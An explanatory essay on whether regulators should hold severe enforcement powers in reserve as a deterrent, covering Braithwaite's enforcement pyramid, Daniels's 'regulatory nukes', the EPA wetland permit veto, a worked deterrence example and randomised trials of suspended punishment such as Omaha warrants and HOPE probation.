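# Should Regulators Hold Escalation Powers in Reserve as a Deterrent?

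## How a power held in reserve is supposed to deter

Most enforcement of business regulation is mild. Inspectors give advice, send warning letters and occasionally impose a fine. The law often also lets regulators take much harsher measures, such as closing a plant, revoking a licence, taking over a bank or stopping the sale of a product, but they seldom do. These harsher powers may have no practical effect, or firms may respond to the letters and fines partly because the powers exist.

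If firms do respond for that reason, a government gains something by giving a regulator severe powers, even if it hopes the regulator will never use them. Two questions then matter for the design of the law: whether the prospect of a severe measure deters more than a measure the regulator has already used, and whether legislators should authorise the steps of escalation before anyone needs them. Criminologists, economists and lawyers have argued about both for decades, mostly in relation to industries such as mining, banking and broadcasting. In 2026 the debate extended to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), as governments used some powers of this kind over developers and considered others.

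### Reserve, exhausted and pre-authorised powers

A *reserve power* is a legal power that a regulator has available but is not currently using, and that is stronger than the powers it normally uses. The regulator may mention it at every meeting or not at all, since firms can read about it in the statute.

An *exhausted power* can add no further threat. A power is exhausted if a firm has already suffered the sanction in full, as when a regulator has permanently revoked its licence. It is also exhausted if the regulator is already applying its strongest measure and the firm still refuses to comply. In this second case, the sanction may still give the firm some reason to comply. A daily fine at its legal maximum, for example, keeps costing the firm money, but if the firm has decided to pay, the regulator has nothing worse to threaten.

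Using a power does not by itself exhaust it. A regulator that suspends a licence for a month and then restores it can suspend it again next year. A power can also be exhausted against one firm but not against others. Revocation can no longer threaten a firm that has lost its licence, but it remains a reserve power over every competitor that still has one.

A *pre-authorised step* is an enforcement step whose legal authority exists before the case arises. Often its *trigger*, the event or measurement that permits or requires the next step, is also set in advance. A permissive trigger allows the regulator to act once a firm misses a target, but the regulator must still be willing to do so. A mandatory trigger requires it to act, so the firm can focus on the target instead of guessing whether the regulator will follow through. Many reserve powers have no trigger of either kind, only a broad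 standard such as the public interest.

*Credibility* means how likely the regulated party thinks it is that the regulator will carry out the threat. A regulator can therefore lack credibility even when it fully intends to act, or have plenty when it is bluffing.

### Why a tall pyramid should keep enforcement mild

The classic argument for keeping strong powers in reserve comes from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990), he observed that two rival theories of why firms obey the law lead to much the same advice for regulators.

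One theory assumes that the firm weighs costs and benefits. John Scholz, an American political scientist, modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other's cooperation, yet both do badly if both try it. The firm wants low costs and can comply or evade, while the regulator wants compliance and can help or punish. If the firm evades, a helpful regulator loses the round and a punitive one gets a long and expensive fight. Scholz argued that when the same two players meet repeatedly, the regulator's best course is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating as long as the firm does, punishing it when it cheats, and cooperating again as soon as it complies. The forgiveness matters as much as the punishment, because a firm that doesn't expect to be forgiven has no reason to start complying again.

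The other theory holds that firms mostly obey the law because it is the law. Braithwaite defended a mixed version, in which most companies comply most of the time out of a sense of obligation, some comply only when it pays, and the same executive can think either way at different times. Persuasion alone encourages the calculating firms to cheat. Heavy punishment is expensive, offends the conscientious firms, and teaches the whole industry to fight rules in court. Braithwaite remarked that a highly punitive mines inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines. So under this theory, too, the regulator should start gently and get tough with firms that cheat.

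Tit-for-tat has only two responses, though, and Braithwaite wanted more. He proposed an *enforcement pyramid*, a ranked set of responses that the regulator climbs only when the lower ones fail. In his illustration, persuasion forms the wide base. Above it come a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, licence suspension or plant closure, and, at the narrow tip, licence revocation. The width of each layer represents its share of enforcement. He cared about the shape rather than these particular layers, which would suit only some industries.

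Reserve powers matter in Braithwaite's account because he concluded that a tall pyramid pushes enforcement down to its base more than a flat one does. If the worst penalty for ignoring a warning letter is a modest fine, a firm can refuse at every stage, knowing the most it can lose. If the dispute can end in revocation, each refusal brings the firm closer to a loss it cannot bear, and it loses least by settling at the bottom. Inspectors also have a reason to settle there, because persuasion costs them less than litigation. Without severe measures at the top, persuasion at the bottom is less likely to work, which is why Braithwaite could recommend enormous powers as a support for gentle regulation.

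He applied the same reasoning to whole industries. A government can start with self-regulation, then move to self-regulation enforced by the state, then to detailed rules with discretionary punishment, and finally to detailed rules with mandatory punishment. An industry association that expects this escalation may press its members to cooperate, because one stubborn firm could lead the government to impose a tougher regime on all of them, including those that broke no rule.

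Braithwaite's evidence was mainly a pattern in a survey. He and his colleagues had sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law, using statistical methods that group cases by many traits at once. One group, which he called *benign big guns*, had huge powers that they never, or hardly ever, used. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, seize gold and raise the deposits that banks had to hold in reserve. Oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig at enormous cost. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could shut a station by revoking its licence, but a consumer association's lawyer described its method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". These agencies also hardly ever brought criminal prosecutions, and in a later summary of the survey Braithwaite added that agencies with weaker powers prosecuted much more often.

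The correlation is striking, but Braithwaite offered it as a basis for speculation and noted that the data could not measure how well the 96 agencies achieved their goals. The survey shows that agencies with strong powers seldom used them, but not that the banks and broadcasters they regulated behaved well. An agency that had grown too friendly with a handful of large companies would also express disapproval informally and leave its legal powers unused, so it would fall into the same group. A regulator of a few big, visible firms may also need fewer prosecutions than a regulator of ten thousand workshops, however strong its powers are.

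Braithwaite himself raised a further doubt. Citing Keith Hawkins, a sociologist who had studied pollution inspectors, he suggested that regulators may be able to bluff their way to an image of invincibility. If so, deterrence depends less on the size of the power, and more on the skill of the people holding it, than the theory implies. He called for fieldwork on how agencies come to be believed.

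The same paper also warns against relying on a single drastic sanction. Some regulators have only one effective power, to suspend or withdraw a licence. This is so drastic that using it is politically impossible and morally unacceptable for all but the most extraordinary offences, so firms do not believe the implied threat to use it if they fail to cooperate. A single overwhelming sanction can therefore deter less than a ladder of smaller ones, and Braithwaite thought this problem was worst where the single sanction is cataclysmic.

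His example of an unusable sanction was putting a television station off the air, but he also counts the Broadcasting Tribunal, which held that power, among his benign big guns. The statute can't explain why revocation would be a bluff in one passage and a quiet source of authority in the other. The difference must depend on what broadcasters believed, and on whether the agency had any options between expressing disapproval informally and closing the station.

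### Making an extreme threat believable

In *When Agencies Go Nuclear* (2012), the American law professor Brigham Daniels later used the term *regulatory nuke* for a power that is highly destructive, either to its target or to a broad part of society, and politically unavailable except in extreme cases. He distinguishes it from the benign big gun by the political taboo against using it. In his account, threats to use a regulatory nuke nearly always have a credibility problem that threats to use a benign big gun do not. His examples include the power of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to revoke broadcast licences, so what counts as a benign big gun in Australia is a regulatory nuke in the United States. Taboos depend on custom and expectation, and Daniels accepts that they shift with time and circumstance.

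He analysed the use of these powers as a game with four decisions, taken in order:

1. The agency decides whether to threaten.
2. The target complies or defies. If the agency has made no threat, the target decides whether to risk a violation anyway.
3. If the target has defied the agency or broken the rule, the agency launches its power or retreats.
4. After a launch, the target decides whether to retaliate, for instance through the courts or through friends in the legislature.

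Each player looks ahead before moving. Suppose an agency expects Congress to strip it of the power after a launch. It will then prefer to retreat when a target defies it. The target can work this out and will defy. The agency can work that out too, so it will probably never threaten. The expected response from Congress, the fourth decision, therefore affects the first, which is whether to threaten at all. An outsider who sees no threats cannot tell whether the agency expects defiance or everybody already obeys it.

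The game comes from Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work on nuclear strategy won him a Nobel prize. Schelling's central observation, which Daniels quotes, is that a threat commits someone to do what he "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the moment came. Carrying it out hurts both sides. Threats therefore cost money when they fail, unlike promises, which cost money when they work. A threat that works perfectly is never carried out, so there are no uses of it to count.

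A dispute over military recruiters at American law schools shows how a power held in reserve can deter some institutions and not others. Several schools barred the recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress gave the Department of Defense the power to cut off federal money to an entire university if any part of it kept recruiters out. Yale received about $300 million a year, most of which went to departments other than the law school. When the law school refused to admit recruiters, the department issued an ultimatum. The school went to court, lost, and let the recruiters in in 2007, so the department never had to cut Yale's funding. Vermont Law School and William Mitchell College of Law faced the same threat but had little to lose, because neither belonged to a large research university. They kept the recruiters out even after losing their federal funds, and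 the department had no further sanction to threaten.

Daniels drew from Schelling six methods for making such a threat believable when everyone knows the agency would rather not act. Several amount to giving up freedom of choice.

The most direct way to make a threat credible is to surrender control over it by setting a tripwire. Schelling wanted a tripwire to be plainly visible, impossible to stumble on and obviously connected to the consequences. A clear statutory rule comes closest. American tax law, for example, clearly forbids tax-exempt charities to endorse political candidates, whereas its rule against devoting a "substantial part" of their activities to lobbying is so vague that charities asked Congress to define it. But Daniels reports that in 2008 thirty-three churches began openly challenging the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to revoke their exemptions for breaking the endorsement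 rule. Each year they preached about the candidates and sent the IRS copies of their sermons. By the time he wrote, the IRS had not responded. The rule was clear, but the IRS still had discretion over whether to enforce it, so it did not work as a tripwire.

A threat can also set a deadline after which harm follows unless the target acts. Schelling called this compellence, to distinguish it from deterrence, which aims only to keep the target from acting. For example, Congress told the Department of Transportation to withhold up to a tenth of federal highway money from states that did not set their drinking age at twenty-one. The weakness of such a threat is that whoever set the deadline can move it. Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, residents of states with substandard driving licences would no longer be able to use them at airport security after a set date. By 2011 the federal government had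 postponed that date three times.

An agency can hand the decision to somebody more determined. In American environmental law this often happens through citizen suits, which let private parties sue an agency that fails to perform a mandatory duty. In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected a clean-air plan for greater Los Angeles because it would miss the statutory deadline of 1975. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, gave the region six months to produce a better plan and said that otherwise EPA would write one itself. The six months passed and EPA did nothing, so cities, organisations and residents who suffered from the smog sued, and a federal court ordered the agency to act. The resulting plan included petrol rationing that could have cut consumption by 82 percent by 1977. It caused a political outcry, and Congress intervened. The mandatory duty had kept EPA from backing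 down, as Schelling's theory says it should, but it could not bind Congress. Triggers written by a legislature generally have this weakness, because the legislature can rewrite them.

Brinkmanship works by raising the chance of disaster without promising it. A television network may fear that a dispute could get out of hand, even though nobody believes that a cautious agency is certain to close it. After the outcry over the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, the FCC reminded Clear Channel, which broadcast the radio host Howard Stern, that it could lose its licences for serious repeated indecency. Clear Channel paid $495,000 in fines and took Stern off the air for a time. The FCC had never revoked a commercial broadcaster's licence over content. Uncertainty about what it might do at a time of public anger was apparently enough, although the fines and the public mood must have contributed too.

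Reputation can make a threat more believable in two more ways. An agency that issues its threat in a press release has more to lose by retreating than one that makes it privately by phone. An agency that deals with many firms can also say truthfully that if it gives way to one, the next will expect the same. But reputation can also weaken a threat. Every violation the FCC had overlooked made its next threat harder to believe, and comedy writers eventually treated the agency as a joke.

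The last method, which returns to the pyramid, is for an agency to break a large threat into smaller ones and carry out the first few, so that the target learns what to expect from the rest. Daniels says that an agency with a nuclear option and very little else is at a real disadvantage, which matches Braithwaite's warning. His example is the IRS, which for a long time could only revoke a charity's tax exemption or do nothing, and mostly did nothing. Congress gave it additional tools in the 1990s because it was unwilling to revoke exemptions.

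Threats still carry risks. Daniels argues that an agency that threatens and then retreats would have done better to keep quiet, because every other target learns something about the agency from the retreat. Using a power carries risks too. The best-known examples, the cancelled football season at Southern Methodist University and the prosecution that destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, made later use of the same sanctions harder to imagine. An agency cannot safely make some threats at all. In 2008 American authorities could not give failing financial institutions much warning of a takeover, since shareholders might have responded by dumping their stock. This is an example of *market response*, which is what investors, customers, depositors or rivals do when a regulator threatens or uses a power. Market response can inflict most of the harm of a sanction before the regulator has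 decided to impose it.

The strength of a threat also depends on the size of its target, which the formal game obscures. Daniels wonders whether the government would have withheld highway money if the states refusing to raise the drinking age had been California, Florida and New York instead of Wyoming, South Dakota and Louisiana. Similarly, a reserve power over a whole industry may deter its small firms more than those that can fight back.

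### The permit vetoes

If a power works mainly through threats, counting how often an agency exercises it will badly understate how much the agency relies on it. Daniels argued this using the example of a power he had once dismissed.

Anyone who wants to put dredged or fill material into American rivers or wetlands generally needs a permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. The Army Corps of Engineers issues most of these permits, but section 404(c) lets EPA prohibit or restrict the use of a site if the discharge would do unacceptable harm to water supplies, fisheries, wildlife or recreation. EPA can use this power, which lawyers call the EPA veto, before anyone applies, while an application is pending, or after the Corps has issued a permit.

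Daniels counted 13 EPA vetoes between 1972 and 2010, while the Corps processed more than 1.3 million permit applications between 1988 and 2010. As a law student, he concluded that he would almost certainly never encounter a veto. A few months into practice, he worked on a case in which EPA threatened one. The parties negotiated a deal, so no veto appears in any record, but he says the threat drove the whole settlement.

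His count is slightly off, because EPA's *Chronology of CWA Section 404(c) Actions* lists the first veto in January 1981 and the thirteenth in January 2011, so only twelve fall within his dates. His two figures also cover different periods. EPA issued seven vetoes from 1988 to 2010, or about one for every 186,000 applications. Vetoes have stayed rare since then. EPA signed its fourteenth in January 2023, against the proposed Pebble mine in Alaska, and the current edition of its fact sheet *Veto Authority* compares the fourteen with about 74,000 permitted activities a year.

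These ratios somewhat exaggerate how rare vetoes are, because most permits cover minor work under general authorisations that nobody would think of vetoing. Blumm and Mering (2015), in *Vetoing Wetland Permits Under Section 404(c) of the Clean Water Act*, cite figures showing that only 4,035 of 86,177 permits in fiscal year 2003 were individual ones that required case-by-case analysis. Vetoes are very rare even as a share of individual permits.

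EPA issued eleven vetoes between 1981 and 1990 and then none until 2008. It also had a lesser step available. Under an agreement with the Army Corps of Engineers, EPA's regional officials can ask for a disputed permit to go up to headquarters for review, which the agencies call elevation. EPA had asked for elevation before seven of the first eleven vetoes, and the Corps had granted only one of those requests, in part. So the early pattern looks like Braithwaite's pyramid, with a request, a refusal, and then the heavy sanction.

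Blumm and Mering read the long period without vetoes after 1990 as success. In their view, the Corps, which Congress had once made responsible for navigation but not for the environment, learned from the earlier vetoes to weigh environmental harm in its own decisions. They suggest that the threat behind elevation may also have given EPA bargaining power over both the Corps and applicants, who could change their plans to avoid a veto. Their account supports holding powers in reserve and, unlike many theoretical accounts, describes an agency that used its power repeatedly before it stopped. On this reading, the eleven vetoes made the threat credible for the next seventeen years.

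Daniels also provides evidence for a less flattering explanation. At the end of the 1980s, EPA began to require that veto decisions go much further up the chain of command, with the Administrator making the final decision. A procedure like that would reduce the number of vetoes even if the Corps had learned nothing. Both explanations predict the same gap in vetoes, so separating them would require knowing how often EPA threatened a veto and how often applicants gave way. Daniels concedes that such threats are often hard to count. His own case is good evidence that veto threats can work, but it doesn't show how often they do.

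The veto may also affect people EPA has never contacted. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that favours less regulation, complained in its *CEI letter to EPA regarding Section 404(c) of the Clean Water Act* that vetoes discourage investors in other projects, since EPA can stop a project that already has its permit or pre-empt one that has not yet applied. The institute has an interest in exaggerating this effect, but the effect it describes is deterrence. The theory tends to overlook that the deterred projects may include some EPA would not have objected to.

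The Pebble veto has reached the fourth decision in Daniels's game. The company behind the mine sued in 2024. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, two Alaska Native village corporations brought a broader challenge in June 2024, asking the court to declare section 404(c) an unconstitutional delegation of legislative power. The Trump administration announced in July 2025 that it would defend the veto, though the parties left open a settlement. The court scheduled a hearing in the company's case for June 2026. If the broader challenge succeeded, using the power against one mine would lead EPA to lose it for every site in the country.

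### A worked example

According to Daniels, a target should comply when compliance costs less than the harm from the sanction multiplied by the probability of suffering it. The example below uses invented numbers to show how severity and credibility trade off.

Suppose a firm gains 10 from each violation. The regulator detects half of all violations and fines the firm 5 for each one it detects. The expected fine is 2.5, so a firm that cares only about money breaks the rule and comes out 7.5 ahead on average.

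Now give the regulator a reserve sanction that would cost the firm 100. The firm believes that the sanction will follow detection with probability *q*, which is the regulator's credibility in numerical form. The expected cost of a violation becomes

0.5 × (5 + 100*q*)

and the firm complies when this exceeds 10. That requires 5 + 100*q* to exceed 20, so *q* must exceed 0.15. The regulator does not need the firm to think the sanction likely. A belief of one in five is enough.

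| What the firm expects after detection | Expected cost of violating | Result (gain is 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 5 only | 2.5 | Violates |
| Fine, plus a sanction of 100 with *q* = 0.2 | 12.5 | Complies |
| Fine, plus a sanction of 1,000 with *q* = 0.01 | 7.5 | Violates |

The sanction of 1,000 is ten times as severe but fails to deter, because the firm thinks it is one-twentieth as likely. This illustrates Braithwaite's warning about cataclysmic sanctions. Deterrence can fall if a legislature makes a power so severe that everyone doubts the regulator would use it. Severity also has a limit, since a firm worth 100 cannot lose 1,000.

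Adding a middle step can make a weak threat deter. Suppose that *q* for the sanction of 100 is only 0.1. The expected cost of violating is then 7.5, and the firm violates. Now suppose the regulator can also impose a temporary suspension, which would cost the firm 20 and which the firm thinks has a 60 percent chance of following detection. With the fine and the suspension alone, the expected cost would be 0.5 × (5 + 12), or 8.5, and the firm would still violate. With all three penalties it is 0.5 × (5 + 12 + 10), or 13.5, and the firm complies. If the firm sees the regulator impose suspensions, it may also come to think the larger sanction more likely, which is the effect that Schelling and Braithwaite both expected from small steps.

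The sanction must also depend on what the firm does. Suppose the firm believes it has a 5 percent chance of suffering the sanction of 100 even if it complies, because of a false alarm or a political change. Its expected loss from complying is then 5. With *q* at 0.2, its expected loss from violating is 12.5, so compliance saves it only 7.5, less than the 10 it could gain from the violation. The threat fails even though the regulator is quite believable. Schelling's requirement that nobody should be able to stumble on a tripwire rests on this logic.

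Unlike the firm in the example, real firms do not know *q*, and people handle small chances of catastrophe badly. Daniels cites psychological research which finds that they worry far too much about some of these risks and ignore others. The example also leaves out conscience, which Braithwaite thought explained most compliance. In 2009 the IRS received nearly 140 million tax returns and recommended 1,269 prosecutions. Daniels uses these figures to show the reach of an unused threat, but admits that Americans pay their taxes for a number of reasons besides fear of prison.

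How much deterrence remains after a regulator uses its reserve sanction depends on the kind of use. Suppose the regulator permanently excluded a firm from government contracts worth 100 to it. The firm survives, now with a grievance, and still trades with private customers and can gain 10 from a violation. Because it has already lost the contracts, the threat of exclusion, which was worth up to 50 in expectation, no longer deters it. The expected cost of violating drops back to 2.5, and the regulator would have to raise the fine from 5 to more than 20 to deter the firm with fines alone.

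Suppose instead that the regulator excludes the firm from contracts until it complies. The firm can then recover what it lost, and the offer to restore its contracts provides much of the incentive to comply that the threat provided before. Tit-for-tat needs sanctions like this, because the regulator can forgive a firm only when there is something left to give back. Winston Harrington's model of pollution control uses a related idea, in which firms move between lighter and heavier treatment according to their record.

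If the regulator can impose the sanction repeatedly, the 100 stays in the formula and only *q* changes. A firm that has seen the regulator act might now put *q* at 0.5, which would raise the expected cost of violating to 27.5. But using the sanction may also have put bystanders out of work, angered the legislature and frightened the regulator's own staff. If firms conclude that no one will use it again, and *q* drops to 0.05, the expected cost is 5 and they go back to violating, even though the sanction is still in the statute.

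## Experiments with suspended punishment for offenders

A regulator cannot revoke licences at random to see which firms behave better afterwards. Police forces and probation services can experiment more freely because they deal with hundreds of similar cases. A few have run randomised trials, all on individuals rather than firms, that come close to comparing a threatened punishment with one that is carried out.

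### Arrest warrants in Omaha

In the early 1980s an experiment in Minneapolis found that arresting the suspect in a minor domestic assault reduced repeat violence more than counselling the couple or sending one of them away. The US National Institute of Justice then paid for similar experiments in six other places. One was Omaha, Nebraska, where in more than 40 percent of eligible cases the suspect had left before the police arrived. *The Omaha Domestic Violence Police Experiment* (Dunford, Huizinga and Elliott, 1989) therefore reported two experiments, one on suspects who were present and one on suspects who had left.

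The second experiment covered 247 cases. In each, officers had grounds to arrest a suspect for a misdemeanour assault on someone the suspect had lived with during the past year. After deciding that a case qualified, officers called headquarters, where a computer assigned it at random. In 111 cases the police asked the city prosecutor for an arrest warrant. In the other 136 they took a report and told the victim how to seek a warrant without them, a service for which the prosecutor's office had traditionally charged $25. The researchers checked police records covering the next six months and interviewed the victims at the end of that period.

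The table shows the results alongside those for suspects who were present. Rearrests are for offences against the same victim, and the injury figures cover only victims who completed the six-month interview.

| Police response | Cases | Suspects rearrested | Victims injured again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect absent, warrant sought | 111 | 5.4% | 21% |
| Suspect absent, no warrant sought | 136 | 11.8% | 37% |
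| Suspect present, arrest | 109 | 11.9% | 21% |
| Suspect present, mediation or separation | 221 | 10.0% | 27% |

For absent suspects, every measure favoured the warrant, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few cases. Only 6 people in the warrant group were rearrested, compared with 16 in the no-warrant group. Of the five outcomes tested, only injury showed a statistically significant difference at the conventional 5 percent level (p = 0.03), though rearrest came close (p = 0.08). The no-warrant group also had slightly more serious cases at the start, but the imbalance was about as large as chance would produce.

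For suspects who were present, arrest made no detectable difference. Dunford and colleagues combined the two findings and suggested that "a pending arrest may be more of a deterrent than an actual arrest". Supporters of reserve powers have cited this conclusion, but it relies on comparing people from two separate experiments. Neither experiment randomly assigned suspects between a warrant and an immediate arrest, and people who leave before the police come may differ from people who stay.

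The share of victims injured again was 21 percent in both the warrant and arrest groups, which also gives little support to the idea that a warrant works better than an arrest. The warrant looks more effective partly because its comparison group did so badly. The warrant group did better than the arrested group on the other four measures, but none of those comparisons was randomised and most of the gaps were small. The largest proportional gap was in rearrests, which are a poor measure of violence. Police had arrested the suspect for a new assault in 4 percent of the cases in which a victim reported new violence or fear of it.

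The authorities often carried out the threat. Prosecutors issued warrants in 87 of the 111 cases, and within six months police had arrested 68 percent of the people named in them, or about half of all the suspects. According to the victims, only about half of the suspects knew that a warrant was coming. The experiment therefore compared a mixture of threatened arrest, actual arrest and official attention with leaving the matter to the victim. It gives fairly good evidence that the mixture worked better. Dunford called the work a pilot study when he published the findings as *System-Initiated Warrants for Suspects of Misdemeanor Domestic Assault* (1990).

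### Deferred prosecution in Birmingham

Operation Turning Point came closer to a direct comparison, because everyone in it was facing prosecution. West Midlands Police ran the trial in Birmingham between 2011 and 2014, with 416 first or second offenders. The trial's protocol, Neyroud, Sherman and Ariel's *Operation Turning Point*, limited it to people with no previous convictions whom the police would otherwise charge. Officers also had to judge them unlikely to do serious harm. Custody staff used an online tool to screen each case and assign it at random.

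Half of the offenders were prosecuted as usual. For the other half, according to Neyroud and Slothower, the police kept the threat of prosecution in place and agreed a contract with each offender, meant to help them stop offending. The police dropped the prosecution only if the offender kept to the contract. More than 90 percent of the offenders received the treatment the tool had assigned.

The deferred group reoffended slightly less often, and slightly fewer of its members reoffended at all. The groups differed more in the seriousness of the new offences. The researchers measured this with the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which weights each crime by the prison time that sentencing guidelines recommend for it. Total harm was 56 percent higher in the prosecuted group, which means it was about 36 percent lower in the deferred group.

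An index of this kind gives a robbery far more weight than a shop theft, so a few grave offences can greatly change the total for 200 people. *Checkpoint*, an account of a later English diversion scheme, describes Turning Point's findings on harm and reoffending as less conclusive than those on cost and victim satisfaction. The campaign group Transform Justice, in *Why avoiding prosecution leads to less crime*, reports that the benefit was much larger for Asian offenders (61 percent less harm) than for white offenders (16 percent), and smallest for black offenders. The Asian figure covers only people who completed the programme. Random assignment does not protect that figure from bias, because people who complete a programme are often those least likely to reoffend anyway.

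The trial also can't separate the effect of the threat from that of the help, since every deferred offender received both. The alternative, prosecution, was often weaker than it sounds, because many cases ended with the charges dismissed. People may also do better simply because they avoid court. A review for the Youth Endowment Fund, *Support, not prosecution, cuts child reoffending, global review finds*, found that informal diversion reduced reoffending among children by an average of 30 percent. Jacques (2025), in *Support, not prosecution, cuts child reoffending, review finds*, explains that informal diversion includes deferred prosecution but also decisions to take no further action, which leave the child under little or no continuing threat.

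A second randomised trial began in north-west London in 2018. The College of Policing's *Turning Point NW-London* gives July 2024 as the trial's completion date but still lists it as ongoing.

### Small, certain punishments in Hawaii and on the mainland

Probation is a suspended punishment, because a person who breaks its conditions can go to prison. But many violations bring only a warning, so probationers may learn to take the threat less seriously. Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), which began in 2004, tried to fix this. It combined close monitoring and frequent drug tests with a quick, predictable sanction for each violation, typically a few days in jail. The sanctions were authorised in advance, with little discretion over when to impose them.

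Supporters credited HOPE with reducing drug use, arrests and returns to prison, and dozens of places in the United States copied it. Lattimore and MacKenzie (2016), in *Does Swift, Certain, and Fair 'Work'*, called the early Hawaiian evidence promising but not yet proven. They led a much larger trial on the mainland, reported with colleagues in *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment* (2016). The trial began in 2012 and randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation in four counties, one each in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas.

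Arrests were largely the same in both groups. Revocation, in which a court ends probation and can send the person to prison, came sooner for HOPE probationers in two counties and later in one. Lattimore and colleagues concluded that HOPE seemed unlikely to offer better outcomes and lower costs for most moderate-to-high-risk probationers. The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), found no overall reduction in arrests, revocations or new convictions, and significantly higher median costs. A separate *Economic Evaluation of the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* attributed the higher costs to more time in custody and in residential treatment.

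The final report rated implementation in the four counties as good to excellent, so poor delivery does not explain the result. The four mainland counties also ran ordinary probation in different ways, and HOPE did not consistently beat it across them. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that ordinary probation in Hawaii was unusually lax and so gave HOPE more room to improve on it.

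Everyone in the HOPE trial, in both groups, faced the threat of prison, and the groups differed in how certain small punishments were. The trial therefore did not test whether a threat works better than a punishment, so Omaha and HOPE together do not prove that it does. The worked example in the previous section relied on a middle step to make a weak threat effective. HOPE is the closest thing to an experimental test of that idea, and in the trial the middle step added cost without reducing crime.

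Punishing every violation with a small sanction may even lead courts to impose the large one more often, because frequent testing finds more violations and each one gives the court another reason to revoke probation. The lower steps of Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid are meant to make the top step rare, but in two of the four counties HOPE led to more revocations than ordinary probation.

Certainty of punishment still matters. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of detection than to the severity of the sentence. HOPE added certainty to ordinary probation, which already involves some checking, and the addition did little for people with long-standing drug problems and criminal records. That result may not apply to a firm that nobody inspects, because it starts with no checking at all.

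### The sword of Damocles

*Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (Braithwaite, 2018) builds a general theory partly on such evidence. It compares the threat of punishment to the sword in Cicero's story of Damocles, which the king hung over a courtier by a single horsehair. Braithwaite argues that the threat has power because the punishment is still pending, and loses some of that power when the punishment is carried out. He therefore recommends that authorities respond to every serious offence but move up his pyramid slowly, adding more support each time the person offends again, while leaving no doubt that continued offending leads to trial and prison.

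He says that carrying out a threat weakens it because courts are overloaded. In most minor cases, he says, the defendant is surprised at how lightly he or she gets off, and fears the next trial less. He supports this with randomised trials in Canberra, which sent some offenders to court and others to a restorative conference, where they met their victims in the presence of both sides' families and friends. Those who went to a conference came out more afraid of future enforcement than those who went to court. His explanation implies only that using a threat weakens it when the punishment turns out milder than people had imagined, so a regulator whose sanction is as harsh as expected might lose nothing by using it.

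Braithwaite also says that the Omaha warrant deterred violence substantially better than either arrest or non-arrest, but the random assignment supports only the comparison with not seeking a warrant. He cites Turning Point for the same effect, although offenders there received a support plan along with the threat of punishment. His theory recommends combining the two, but a trial of both together cannot show how much the threat contributed. He thinks evaluators of HOPE should record how much support and escalation each local programme contained, since versions of it differed. That is reasonable, but it also lets defenders of the theory attribute a bad result to too little support. Braithwaite calls the evidence for his approach "no more than suggestive".

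Braithwaite's advice on how to threaten also differs from the advice Daniels took from Schelling. Citing psychological experiments, Braithwaite argues that open threats provoke defiance, and that mild punishments usually provoke more defiance than compliance. He wants the severe sanction to remain a threat in the background, without anyone threatening the individual with it. He therefore proposes publishing the whole sequence of escalation as a general policy, so that people know what follows without hearing it as a challenge. A published sequence would also serve as the kind of tripwire Schelling wanted.

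According to the theory, an authority that cannot punish everyone can still deter offenders by threatening to concentrate on whoever offends next. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police told gangs that they could not pursue every crime, but would pursue every offence and parole breach by every member of the next gang to use a gun. No gang wanted to go first, so the threat restrained all of them. Braithwaite reports that shootings and homicides fell by more than 30 percent. A review he cites found a moderate reduction in crime across eleven evaluations of similar schemes, only one of which was randomised.

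### From offenders to firms

In some ways firms should be easier to deter than the people in these experiments. In about half the Omaha cases, officers believed the suspect had been drinking, whereas a board of directors can spend months on a decision and pay for advice. But good advice also makes a firm harder to bluff. Research that Braithwaite cites found that tax audits raised the income people later reported by 8 percent on average. When an audit found nothing owing, however, reported income fell in the short term, perhaps because the taxpayer had learned how little an auditor could detect. Corporate lawyers who handle many investigations can learn how little regulators detect before their own client is investigated.

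Lawyers can also soften the sanction. American prosecutors offer companies deferred prosecutions that resemble Turning Point in form, but a multinational has far more bargaining power than a first offender arrested in Birmingham. Braithwaite considers deferred prosecution a powerful tool in principle, but concedes that its use against corporations "has often approximated doing nothing" in serious cases.

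Firms can respond to the threat of a sanction by lobbying, which the experiments could not capture. A large company may be able to get a regulator's power removed, which is the last move in Daniels's game, whereas a suspect in Omaha had no prospect of persuading the legislature to abolish arrest warrants. How much a company fears the sanction therefore depends partly on its political strength.

Suspended punishment is harder to apply to corporations because the person punished may not be the one who broke the law. A probationer who fails a drug test goes to jail, but a corporate fine falls on the shareholders, and the manager responsible may already have collected a bonus and left. *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite, 2022) responds with the legal scholar Brent Fisse's principle that everyone responsible should answer for the offence, including executives,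 subsidiaries and auditors. The article also cites work on financial corporations that averaged more than two offences a week. Where detection is rare and penalties are small beside the profits, deterrence is close to zero, so a suspended punishment for such a firm would need both inspectors and heavier penalties to work.

One finding from the domestic violence research may apply better to regulation. By the early 1990s, further replications of the Minneapolis experiment had shown that arrest reduced repeat offending among suspects with jobs but increased it among the unemployed. People with more to lose responded to the sanction, as Yale did in the dispute over military recruiters. An established bank with a valuable licence resembles the employed suspect, while a company that is nearly insolvent or was set up for a single fraud has less reason to fear a sanction.

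There is less direct evidence on companies, and it comes mostly from tax. Braithwaite describes authorities that could not prosecute everyone in an illegal tax shelter, so they announced that they would prosecute the first to enter one after a stated date. He considers this extremely effective against wealthy individuals and corporations. He also reports that an escalating programme aimed at multinationals that shifted profits abroad raised an extra billion dollars in tax for every million spent on it. These are observations of what companies paid after the policy changed, without a randomly chosen comparison group. Braithwaite accepts that they cannot show whether companies paid because of the last step up the pyramid or some combination of earlier ones.

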